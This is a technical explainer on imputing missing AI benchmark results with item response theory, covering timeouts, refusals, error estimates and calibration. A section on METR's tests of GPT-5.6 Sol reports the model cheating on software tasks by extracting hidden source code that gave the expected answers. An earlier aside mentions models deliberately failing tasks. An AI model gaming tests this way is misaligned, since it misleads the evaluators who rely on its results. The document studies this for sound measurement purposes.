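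In cyber tests, it matters why an environment broke. A server failure that affects all runs equally doesn't bias the imputed scores. But a nearly correct exploit might crash the program it attacks, and the evaluator would then lose results on tasks where the model was close to succeeding.

With refusals, the evaluator first has to decide what the score is meant to measure. If it should describe what a user gets from the model, a refusal is a failure and the cell isn't empty. If it should describe what the model could do without its safety training, the refusal hides the answer. The refused tasks are probably the ones that look most harmful, and the model may be better or worse at those than their difficulty suggests. (A model that deliberately fails a task causes a different problem, since it leaves a misleading result rather than a gap.)

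People sometimes skip a benchmark because they expect the model to do badly on it, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists this among the common causes of missing data. The gap is still ignorable if their expectation rests entirely on results in the matrix, but not if it rests on private trial runs.

### Why a timeout carries information

A time or token limit can be part of the task. If the rules allow a million tokens and the model uses them all without solving the task, it has failed, and the evaluator should record a 0. Scoring is harder when the limit has nothing to do with the task, such as when a server drops long connections.

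Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task. It finishes in time in 90% of the attempts that would succeed, but in only 60% of those that would fail, because it keeps trying things. Out of 100 attempts, the evaluator sees 45 successes and 30 failures, a success rate of 60%. Dropping the timeouts has multiplied the observed odds of success by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

If the same two percentages hold for every task, the odds go up by the same factor at every difficulty. In the 1PL model this adds log 1.5, about 0.4 logits, to the estimated ability, assuming the difficulties are correct. On the benchmark in the invented example, a model with a true ability of 0 should score 35%, but the inflated estimate predicts 41%.

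Running more tasks doesn't remove this bias. Repeating each unfinished run under the same time limit until one finishes doesn't remove it either, because the evaluator still sees only attempts that finish. A longer limit would help. The bias can also make the estimated score too low, if the model gives wrong answers quickly and needs a long time for right ones.

Results from GIM, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues, give some idea of how common such gaps are. An attempt counted as failed if it returned nothing usable. Across 53 combinations of model and thinking budget, the failure rate ranged from 0 to about 13%, with a median of 1.1%. A few combinations with large thinking budgets failed on 8–13% of attempts, because longer reasoning is more likely to run into timeouts, server errors and context limits. Some very small or heavily compressed models had similar rates because their output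 collapsed.

The researchers treated all of these failures as missing data. This is hard to defend for the small models, because a model whose output collapses has failed at the task. It is more reasonable for the large thinking budgets, but it may still introduce some bias. Patel and colleagues found that the number of tokens per problem rises roughly exponentially with difficulty, so the failures are probably concentrated on hard problems. This concentration alone would be harmless, because the IRT model accounts for difficulty. There would be bias if, among equally hard problems, the longest attempts were also the least successful.

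GPT-5.4's two highest settings scored very close to each other, and their order depended on how failed attempts were scored. With failures counted as zero, the highest setting averaged 0.616 and the next one down 0.620. Since 2.3% of the attempts at the highest setting failed, its average could have been anywhere from 0.616 to 0.639 if none had failed. The researchers inspected the answers where both settings had produced one and judged those from the highest setting at least as good, but this comparison leaves out the failed attempts. The IRT abilities are 1.23 and 1.21, and most of the 95% intervals on the leaderboard extend about 0.05 in each direction, so the data don't really establish either order.

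### The disputed runs of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran into a much larger problem of this kind in June 2026. It tests models on software tasks and reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculate it by fitting the curve

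p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time that skilled people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope. With log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, this closely resembles the 1PL model. The main difference is that METR takes the difficulty from human working time, so even a task that no AI model has solved gets a usable value. METR also gives each model its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared this with a version that uses one slope for all models, which is a 1PL model with fixed difficulties. The single slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Human time is an imperfect substitute for difficulty, though. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models.

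METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
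| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving the runs out treats them as ignorable missing data. It also removed all the data for several long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The interval is so wide because few long tasks still had data.

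The 71-hour estimate also depends on the assumption that, among tasks of the same length, the model was no more likely to cheat on those it would have failed honestly, which seems doubtful. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, 71 hours is too high and 11.3 hours is closer to what it can do honestly. If it cheats on tasks it could have solved anyway, 11.3 hours is too low. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

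### The range that needs no assumption

An evaluator can't tell from the response matrix alone whether the gaps are ignorable, because checking would require the missing results. The evaluator can still calculate how much the score would change if they weren't. In the invented example, if the model's odds of success on each missing task are half what the IRT model predicts from θ̂ = 0, the full score falls from 35% to 28%. If the odds are twice the prediction, it rises to 43%. Allowing a factor of three in either direction gives a range from 25% to 48%. The appropriate factor depends on why the tasks were not run. No allowance is needed if they were left out based on known difficulty, while timeouts like those described above could justify a factor of 1.5 or more.

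Without a limit on the factor, the score could be anywhere from 12% (counting every missing task as a failure) to 91% (counting every one as a success). This range holds regardless of why the tasks were not run or how badly the IRT model fits.

The width of the range is the share of tasks without a result, 79 percentage points in this case. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, it would be 12 points if the model attempted 250 of the 285 tasks and 89 points if it attempted 30. Readers could calculate the range if CAISI published how many tasks V4 Pro attempted and how many it solved.

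## How uncertain is an imputed score?

The range from 12% to 91% needs no assumptions, but it is too wide for most purposes. An evaluator who accepts that the gaps are ignorable and that the 1PL model holds can instead put a standard error on the 35%. Its size depends partly on what the evaluator wants the score to describe.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

A score of 35% can describe how well the model does on these 285 tasks, or how well it would do on tasks of this kind in general, with the 285 as a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because another 285 tasks of the same kind might have been easier or harder.

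Suppose the model in the invented example had attempted all 285 tasks once. The result on a task with a success chance of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.146 over the three groups. The chances also differ from task to task, with a variance of 0.081. Only the 0.146 matters for benchmark accuracy, because the list of tasks is fixed. For generalized accuracy both matter, and they add up to 0.227, or 0.35 × 0.65, which is the p(1 − p) in the usual formula for a standard error. Repeating every task reduces the 0.146 but leaves the 0.081 alone. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

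| Attempts at each task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, shows the same pattern in real data. It compares ways of calculating 95% intervals for models' accuracy on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. This gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. An evaluator can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy by running each question several times. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw from a distribution, narrows them further by assuming more about the data. It is closely related to the 1PL model. All the methods gave similar estimates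 of accuracy. Because valid intervals are narrower for benchmark accuracy, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Two sets of BIG-Bench Hard questions in the same publication show why the split matters. One set is about reading small tables and the other is about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The tested models averaged about 83% on each. With one attempt per question and equal numbers of questions, the usual formula would give both sets about the same error. But the models answered each table question more consistently, and the table questions differed more from one another. Benchmark accuracy is therefore more certain for the table questions, and repeating them would do less to improve the estimate of generalized accuracy.

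The standard errors in CAISI's July table match the usual formula, so they are appropriate for estimates of generalized accuracy. CAISI doesn't say that it is estimating generalized accuracy, although it helped produce AI 800-3, which asks evaluators to define what they are estimating.

Imputation has a more modest aim than either of these, which is to predict the score that one complete run would have produced, including the effects of chance in that run. The calculation below starts with the error in that prediction and later uses it to find the error for tasks of this kind.

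### Errors in ability, and luck on the missing tasks

Even if every difficulty is exactly right, the imputed score can differ from the full-run score because the estimate of θ is off, because the model would have had good or bad luck on the tasks it didn't attempt, or both.

The error in θ follows from the information formula that adaptive tests use. In the 1PL model, each attempted task contributes p(1 − p), and the standard error of θ̂ is one over the square root of the total:

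SE(θ̂) = 1/√I, where I = Σ p(1 − p) over the attempted tasks.

At θ = 0, each of the 60 attempted tasks contributes 0.197, so I is 11.8 and the standard error is 0.29 logits.

To convert this error into tasks, the evaluator needs the rate at which the predicted number of successes changes with ability. For a single task, that rate is the slope of the curve, which is again p(1 − p). Let J be the sum of these slopes over the missing tasks. The 130 missing tasks from the easiest and middle groups contribute 0.197 each and the 95 hardest contribute 0.045 each, so J is 29.9. An error of 0.29 logits in ability therefore shifts the prediction by 0.29 × 29.9, or 8.7 tasks.

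Even if θ were known exactly, the number of successes on the missing tasks would still vary by luck. The variance is the same sum, J, which is 29.9, so the standard deviation is 5.5 tasks.

The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

SE(S) = (1/N) · √(J²/I + J).

For the example, this gives a standard error of √(8.7² + 5.5²) = 10.3 tasks, or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval around the score of 35% is therefore 28% to 42%, but only if the missing results are ignorable. Halving or doubling the odds of success on the missing tasks moved the score to 28% or 43%, so a bias of that size would shift the score by about as much as the interval's margin of error.

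Most of the 3.6 points comes from error in the ability estimate, which could be reduced by estimating ability from other benchmarks as well. CAISI's rating for V4 Pro, 800 ± 28, has a standard error of about 14 points, or 0.08 logits. If the model in the invented example had an ability estimate that precise, the error in its imputed score would drop from 3.6 to 2.1 points, nearly all of it from luck. However, most of the extra precision would come from tasks outside cyber, and V4 Pro's uneven results make it doubtful that a single ability determines performance on all of them. The standard error is calculated on the assumption that one does, so it may be too small.

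### How well can 35 models calibrate a task?

The calculation so far treats the difficulties as known, but they are also estimates, and each comes from fewer results than an ability does. The 1PL formula is symmetrical between models and tasks, so the standard error of a difficulty is also one over the square root of a sum of p(1 − p), now over the models that attempted the task. Each term is at most 0.25, when a model has an even chance of solving the task, and is lower on a hard benchmark where many models nearly always fail. If the terms average 0.15 across 35 models, their sum is 5.25 and the standard error is 0.44 logits. The 95% interval is then ± 0.86 logits, so the odds of solving the task could be more than double, or less than half, what the estimate implies.

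This agrees with the rules of thumb that psychometricians use. Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, puts the standard error of a difficulty between 2/√N and 3/√N for N test-takers, which is 0.34 to 0.51 for 35. He gives these sample sizes for the 1PL model:

| Precision of a difficulty | Test-takers needed | Size for most purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 logit, 95% confidence | 16 to 36 | 30 |
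| Within half a logit, 95% confidence | 64 to 144 | 100 |
| Definitive or high-stakes use | 250 or more | 250 |

The lower figures apply when the test-takers are well matched to the questions. CAISI's 35 models are enough for the first row at best, and it isn't clear that all 35 attempted CTF-Archive-Diamond.

Linacre also suggests that a question needs at least eight right and eight wrong answers before its difficulty is reasonably certain to be within a logit of a stable value. A hard benchmark will have many tasks that fall short of this. If half of 35 models solve a task, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.34 logits. If three solve it, the figure is 0.6, and if only one does, it is 1.0. (These are minimums, which apply if the 35 models are equally able.)

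If no model has solved a task, the prior determines its estimated difficulty. Suppose this were true of all 95 tasks in the hardest group, and the prior put their difficulty at 3 logits when it was really 2. The new model would then solve about 11 of them instead of 4.5, and its score would be 2.4 points higher than estimated. If their difficulty were really 4, its score would be 1.0 point lower than estimated. For a model with an ability of 3, overestimating the difficulty by one logit would make the estimated score 7.7 points too low, because such a model has a real chance of solving each task.

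The prior probably has a limited effect on V4 Pro's imputed score. GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 285 challenges, so there are at most 84 that no model in CAISI's set solved. V4 Pro's overall rating is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, which divides its odds of solving a given task by about 14. If GPT-5.5 had a 30% chance of solving a task and failed, V4 Pro would have a chance of about 3%. The prior would have a much larger effect on the imputed score of a model stronger than GPT-5.5.

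Human judgements of difficulty may be a poor basis for the prior on unsolved tasks. In the NIST results, the difficulty labels that question writers gave to GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

### When errors in difficulty cancel out

An error of 0.44 logits per task sounds serious next to an error of 0.29 in ability, but the two have very different effects. There is only one ability, and an error in it pushes all 225 predictions the same way. If the errors in difficulty are independent, some predictions come out too high and others too low, and most of the error cancels. In the invented example, independent errors of 0.44 logits in all 285 difficulties add about 2.0 tasks:

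| Source of error | Tasks | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Luck on the missing tasks | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Independent errors in the difficulties | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| All three | 10.5 | 3.7 |

Human exams provide evidence of this cancelling. *Item Recalibration and Stability* (Lunz and Bergstrom, 1995) re-estimated the difficulties of exam questions from groups of only 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulty estimates were quite unstable, yet no candidate's estimated ability moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits.

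That is reassuring about θ̂ but less so about the imputed score, which uses the difficulties again to predict the missing results. An error shared by all 285 difficulties cancels out because θ̂ shifts by the same amount, but an error that affects only the missing tasks doesn't cancel at all. A poor prior can cause such an error by misplacing the difficulties of all the unsolved tasks in the same direction.

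Researchers sometimes check a calibration by leaving out one model at a time. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this with 12 models on ten mathematics and coding benchmarks, and the re-estimated difficulties have an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. The paper concludes that 12 models are enough to estimate difficulties stably. This seems too generous, because each new fit uses 11 of the original 12 models and would agree closely with the original fit even if both were far from the truth. With 12 models and an average p(1 − p) of 0.15, the standard error of a difficulty would be about 0.75 logits. Splitting the models into two halves, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* did for discriminations, is a harder test.

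The software that does the fitting matters as well. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated response matrices with task parameters and ability distributions taken from six widely used language model benchmarks. They used three IRT models and 18,000 conditions, and compared four estimation tools that recent benchmark studies have relied on:

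- marginal maximum likelihood;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates many sets of parameters in proportion to how plausible they are;
- variational inference, which replaces that slow process with a simpler approximate distribution;
- a neural network that learns abilities and task parameters together.

The classical tools could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. The scalable tools could finish, but they gave unreliable task parameters and rankings when the set of models was small or its abilities didn't follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI models often don't, for example when a set mixes a few frontier models with many older ones. With 35 models, an evaluator has good reason to prefer a slower tool if their computer can run it.

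All of these standard errors hold only if the 1PL formula is right. A 2PL fit could give a different score from the same 60 results, and neither fit's standard error would include that difference.

### Why filling in the table once understates the error

If an evaluator puts the 225 predicted chances into the empty cells and treats the row as 285 real results, the average is still 35%, but the usual calculation understates its error. Dividing the standard deviation of the filled-in row by the square root of 285 gives 2.1 percentage points, less than the 2.8 that 285 real results would give. The figure is too low because the calculation counts 285 results when there are only 60, and because the predictions vary less than real successes and failures do.

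Refitting the IRT model to the filled-in row also understates the uncertainty in the ability estimate. The information would rise from 11.8 to 41.6 and the standard error would fall from 0.29 to 0.16 logits, even though there are no new test results.

Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, describes treating imputation as prediction as the most common source of trouble with missing data, and cites an older maxim, "Imputation is not prediction." In his example, one variable is missing about half its values in a set of 5,000 pairs of related numbers. If the analyst replaces each missing value with its best prediction, the filled-in points all lie on a straight line, and a regression of the complete variable on the filled-in one gives a slope of about 1.5, when the true slope is 1. Drawing each missing value at random from the range of plausible values gives a slope of about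 1.03. Filling in IRT's predicted probabilities doesn't bias a plain benchmark average in this way, but it does remove the scatter that an evaluator needs to calculate the error.

### Multiple imputation

Donald Rubin's solution was to fill in the table several times, with different plausible values each time, and to use the disagreement between the versions as a measure of uncertainty. This is multiple imputation. For the invented example, one version takes three steps:

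1. Draw an ability at random from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.29.
2. For each of the 225 missing tasks, calculate the chance of success at that ability and draw a success or a failure with that chance.
3. Add the successes to the 35 real ones and divide by 285.

Suppose the first draw gives an ability of 0.3. The expected number of successes on the missing tasks is then 74 instead of 65. The random draws might give 73 successes, for a score of 38%.

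After m versions, the evaluator reports the average score. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) · B,

where B is the variance of the scores between versions and W is the variance that the score would have if every result in the table were real. The extra 1/m allows for the small number of versions.

Suppose that five versions give scores of 31, 34, 35, 37 and 38%. The average is 35%, and the variance between versions, B, is (16 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 9)/4 = 7.5. If the target is the score from one full run on the fixed list, the variance within each version, W, is 0, because a completed run gives that score exactly. The total variance, T, is then 1.2 × 7.5 = 9, and the standard error is 3.0 points. If the target is generalized accuracy, W is 2.8², or about 8, because the tasks are a sample. T rises to about 17 and the standard error to 4.1 points.

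The formula derived earlier gave 3.6 points for the full run, and the 3.0 is lower only because five draws measure their own spread badly. With so few, the evaluator should also multiply the standard error by 2.8 instead of 1.96, which gives an interval of about 27% to 43% for the full run. There is little reason to stop at five when a computer can make thousands of draws in seconds. With many draws, the errors settle at 3.6 points for one full run and 4.6 for tasks of this kind. (For benchmark accuracy as Keller and colleagues define it, which averages out the luck of a single run, W is 2.3² and the error is 4.3.)

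Step 1 is easy to forget. An evaluator who keeps θ at its best estimate and draws only the successes and failures captures the luck and omits the larger error in ability. The errors for tasks of this kind compare as follows:

| Treatment of the 225 missing tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Fill in the predicted chances and treat them as results | 2.1 |
| Draw successes and failures, with ability fixed at 0 | 3.4 |
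| Draw the ability as well | 4.6 |

### Plausible values in school surveys

Educational surveys have used the same idea for decades. In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), each pupil answers only a small part of the question pool. *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size on Group-Score Proficiency Estimates* (Xi and Mazzeo, 2023) describes an eighth-grade mathematics test with 177 questions, of which a pupil typically sees 20 to 40. That is too few to measure one pupil's ability precisely, but the survey only needs results for groups. The psychometrician Robert Mislevy therefore adapted multiple imputation to ability itself. Analysts draw several possible values of each pupil's ability, called plausible values, from the range that fits the pupil's answers and background. They calculate the group's result once with each set of draws and combine the results with Rubin's formula.

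Step 1 above draws a plausible value for an AI model's ability. NAEP stops there because abilities are its end product, but imputing a benchmark score also requires drawing the model's successes and failures.

NAEP's standard procedure treats the question parameters as known, as the three steps do, so its standard errors are probably too small. Xi and Mazzeo measured the effect with simulated answers from samples of 500 to 10,000 pupils per question and from the whole population of about 140,000. They repeated each simulation 500 times and compared results from estimated parameters with results from the true ones. Estimating the parameters did not add very much variation, although small samples made it hard to recover the lower end of the ability range. With 35 models, errors in difficulty are almost four times as large as with their smallest sample of 500 pupils, so the finding doesn't carry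 over to a calibration like CAISI's.

### Drawing the difficulties too

A fuller form of multiple imputation draws new task difficulties as well as a new ability for each version of the table. Markov chain Monte Carlo provides these draws directly, and they preserve any errors that the difficulties share. The error budget's figure of 2.0 tasks doesn't include those shared errors.

The evaluator can also estimate the error with a bootstrap. This means drawing 35 models at random, with replacement, from the 35 in the calibration set, then refitting the difficulties and imputing the score again. The spread of the imputed scores over many repetitions estimates the error. Näf recommends a bootstrap for imputation methods that don't come from a Bayesian model, because Rubin's formula tends to understate their variance. He also warns that there is no deep theory behind it and that it needs large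 samples. A bootstrap also doesn't correct a biased method. In one of his simulations, the 95% intervals from a method that fills in predictions contained the true value only 35% of the time with 1,000 observations and 45.5% with 2,000. Three methods that draw from a distribution reached the intended coverage with 2,000. A calibration set of 35 models is far smaller than either sample, and a task that none of them solved stays unsolved in every resample, so the bootstrap can't estimate how uncertain its difficulty is.

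More elaborate approximations can fail in less obvious ways. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, added uncertainty estimates to a neural IRT model of 12 language models and 29,309 questions. He tested them on held-out results by comparing the predicted chances of success with how often the models succeeded. When he sampled only the abilities, the typical gap was 5 to 7 percentage points. When he sampled each question's discrimination and difficulty together, the gap grew to between 18 and 26 points, and ten times more data didn't help. The formula multiplies the two quantities, and his approximation couldn't handle their combined uncertainty. Holding the discriminations fixed brought the gap back down to about 8 points.

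His final intervals were so wide that they clearly separated only 2 of the 66 possible pairs of models. This is hard to believe, because plain accuracy on the same data set would have a standard error of well under one percentage point. The overlap may be due more to the approximation than to the models. The best way to find out whether an interval is too wide or too narrow is to check it against results that the evaluator has held back.

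Better calculations also can't make up for missing data. Uto and Ito (2025), in *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation*, note that IRT's ability estimates get worse as the share of missing scores grows. They use AI to fill in missing grades for answers that already exist. In one experiment, they took 33 language models' answers to 100 writing tasks, removed between 10% and 80% of the human grades, and had GPT-4o grade the answers whose grades were removed. The AI grades add information because they depend on what the model wrote. An evaluator whose grading system failed could do the same, but this method can't score a task the model never attempted.

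### What error would belong next to V4 Pro's 32%?

An error that readers could compare with the others in CAISI's July table would have to include the sampling of tasks, because theirs do. The rest depends mainly on how many tasks V4 Pro attempted. If a model attempts a random selection from the invented benchmark, and the difficulties are exact, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Tasks attempted | Error in predicting one full run | Error for tasks of this kind |
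|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 120 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 285 | 0 | 2.8 |

The real difficulties of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks will differ, so these figures are only a guide. With 250 tasks attempted, V4 Pro's error would be close to the 2.7 to 3.0 points CAISI reports for the measured scores. With 30 tasks attempted, the 95% interval around its 32% would run from about 18% to 46%.

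## When does the IRT model misdescribe AI systems?

All of these intervals assume that the 1PL formula is correct. The formula assumes that a single ability governs a model's results on every task, that each task is equally difficult for all models, that results on different tasks are independent once ability is fixed, and that the odds of success rise with ability at the same rate on every task. If one of these assumptions fails, the imputed score can be wrong by far more than its standard error.

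### One ability for mathematics and cyber tasks

Suppose the invented benchmark tests cyber skills, but the evaluator estimates θ from mathematics and science benchmarks. The model's ability is 1 in mathematics and science but 0 in cyber. Using 1 instead of 0 raises the predicted chances of success on the missing tasks from 73%, 27% and 5% to 88%, 50% and 12%. The expected number of successes among them rises from 64.9 to 97.3, and the imputed score rises from 35% to 46%. With an ability estimate as precise as CAISI's rating for V4 Pro, the 95% interval would run from 42% to 51%, which excludes 35%.

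The 60 cyber results would reveal this error. A model with an ability of 1 should solve about 45 of those tasks, but this one solved 35. Luck typically changes the total by about 3, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10. If the model had attempted only ten tasks in the same mix, the gap would be less than 2, and the evaluator couldn't distinguish it from luck.

CAISI's May table allows a rougher check. CAISI rated Opus 4.6 199 points above V4 Pro, so if a single ability described each model, Opus 4.6 should score higher on every benchmark, apart from luck. But V4 Pro led by 1 to 5 points on all three mathematics benchmarks and on the science benchmark FrontierScience, while it trailed by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Luck could explain any one of the small leads, but together they suggest the two models have different strengths.

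### Is there one dominant dimension?

Benchmarks that test different things tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The median was 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 within the same category. However, Epoch AI warns that sparse results spread over several years push these correlations up, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlations are less informative about models released around the same time, which are often the ones an evaluator wants to compare.

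Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component captures about half of the variance and gives similar positive weights to many benchmarks. The second, which is only borderline significant, rises with scores on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and falls with scores on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranking models on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

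The post suggests that the first component may dominate either because one underlying ability improves everything or because developers work on many separate abilities at the same time. Past scores would look much the same either way. But if the abilities are separate, a developer that invests in mathematics and neglects cyber work will produce a model whose mathematics scores are a poor basis for imputing its cyber score.

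Correlations alone can't show whether AI systems have two related abilities or one general ability plus an additional ability specific to each area. *Validity*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, shows that both can produce exactly the same correlations.

The largest test of these structures comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They used factor analysis, which explains correlations between results by a small number of unobserved abilities, on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They compared six structures:

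| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (RMSEA) | AUC | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Benchmark abilities that depend on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general ability plus an unrelated addition for each benchmark (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
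| The same, with correlated additions | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The last two columns describe predictions of held-out results. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure.

Hardy and colleagues found a strong general factor but called the assumption of a single dimension untenable. That seems right as a description of the leaderboard. However, a single general ability predicted individual results only slightly worse than the bifactor structure did, with an average error of 0.23 against 0.21. The two structures with freely correlated factors matched the correlations well but predicted much worse, which is typical of overfitting.

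The small difference may still understate the risk for an imputed score. When a model is weaker at cyber work than its general ability suggests, the imputed results on all the missing cyber tasks will tend to be too high, and these errors add up, as they did in the invented example. The general factor is also closely correlated with the number of parameters in a model, so a leaderboard that mixes small and large models will show a stronger general factor than a set of frontier models would. When the researchers ranked the models by the general factor, only one of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed there.

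### Giving each model several abilities

Multidimensional IRT replaces the single θ with several abilities. For two of them, the formula is

p = σ(a_j1 θ_1 + a_j2 θ_2 − b_j),

where a_j1 and a_j2 are the weights of the two abilities in task j, and b_j sets how hard the task is. Take a model with a mathematics ability of 1 and a cyber ability of 0, and a task with b = 1. If the task depends only on cyber ability, with a weight of 1, the model has a 27% chance. If it depends only on mathematics, the chance is 50%. With a weight of 0.5 on each, it is 38%.

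In this formula, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. That may be wrong for tasks that require both abilities, such as a challenge where the model must break a cipher before it can exploit a program.

The bifactor structure has a similar formula. Each task depends on the general ability θ_0 and on one specific ability θ_m for its benchmark or domain:

p = σ(a_j0 θ_0 + a_jm θ_m − b_j).

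Fixing both weights at 1 gives the 1PL model with an offset for each benchmark, the compromise that Liao and colleagues proposed. It would suit a small calibration set like CAISI's, because it adds a few parameters for each AI model and none for each task. But the offset can correct a score only if the AI model has attempted enough tasks in that domain.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional IRT to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 didn't specify in advance what each benchmark measures, and repeated fits produced the same two dimensions, general reasoning and safety. Scores on all six reasoning benchmarks, which range from competition mathematics to following instructions, correlated with the reasoning dimension at 0.67 to 0.97. This supports using a single ability to model capability tests of that kind. However, none of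 the 16 benchmarks consisted of long agentic tasks, and all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier.

A benchmark's label does not reliably indicate which ability the benchmark measures. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes and usually counts as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety. An evaluator who groups benchmarks into domains by label and fits one ability per domain could therefore assign some benchmarks to the wrong ability.

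BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. This shows the value of accounting for which questions are hard, but not that the second dimension helped, because the comparison didn't include a one-dimensional IRT model, which would also account for difficulty.

### Tasks that are harder for some models than for others

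Two models with the same ability can still find a task unequally hard. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. For two groups of models, one can write it as

p = σ(θ − δ_j − γ_j G),

where G is 1 for models in the second group and 0 for the others, and γ_j is the extra difficulty of task j for the second group. The groups could be two developers' models, or models with and without a certain kind of training data. Epoch AI's second component shows what this might look like across developers. At the same general capability, Claude models do better on agentic tasks and OpenAI's do better on some mathematics and vision tests.

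If γ were the same for every task, the results would look exactly as if the second group had less ability. The analyst therefore needs some tasks, called anchors, that work the same way in both groups. Suppose the analyst fits each group separately and finds that three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for the first group and 0, 1 and 3 for the second. If the first two tasks are anchors, the second scale sits one logit higher. Subtracting that logit leaves the third task one logit harder for the second group.

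*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses this method to compare translated benchmarks. Its anchors are the quarter of tasks whose difficulty ranks vary least between languages. This is somewhat circular, since a shift that affects most tasks equally would also move the anchors and go unnoticed.

The researchers ran about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages (MGSM) and multiple-choice questions in seven (Global MMLU). They fitted IRT separately to each language. If difficulty and discrimination were fixed properties of a task, the languages would agree on them. For the mathematics problems, the agreement was:

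| Parameter | Kendall's W (1 = all languages agree on the order) | Average rank correlation between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, 1PL | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Guessing, 3PL | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Discrimination, 2PL | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Task difficulty carries over moderately well between languages, but discrimination barely carries over. The correlation for difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. On the multiple-choice questions, science and medicine were more consistent across languages than the other subjects. Random error in the estimates is probably not the main cause of the instability, because separate fits to two halves of the models agreed strongly within each language. The paper traces the instability to particular tasks that become harder or easier in translation, rather than to a uniform effect of each language.

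These results come from testing the same models on altered tasks. For an evaluator, the closest parallel may be a change of prompt, agent software or token budget between calibration and the new test. CAISI controls its agent software and token budgets across benchmarks to guard against this.

Differences between developers are harder to check with CAISI's data. If an analyst split 35 models into two halves and estimated a task's difficulty in each, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.9 logits (using the average p(1 − p) of 0.15 from earlier). Only shifts of more than about 1.7 logits would be detectable, and correcting for testing 285 tasks at once would raise that threshold. An analyst who finds a shifted task can drop it from the ability estimate or give it a separate difficulty for each group. With so few models, it may be more realistic to test whole categories of tasks,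 such as web attacks or cryptography, than single tasks.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test tasks, or their solutions, were in a model's training data. It can distort both sides of the formula.

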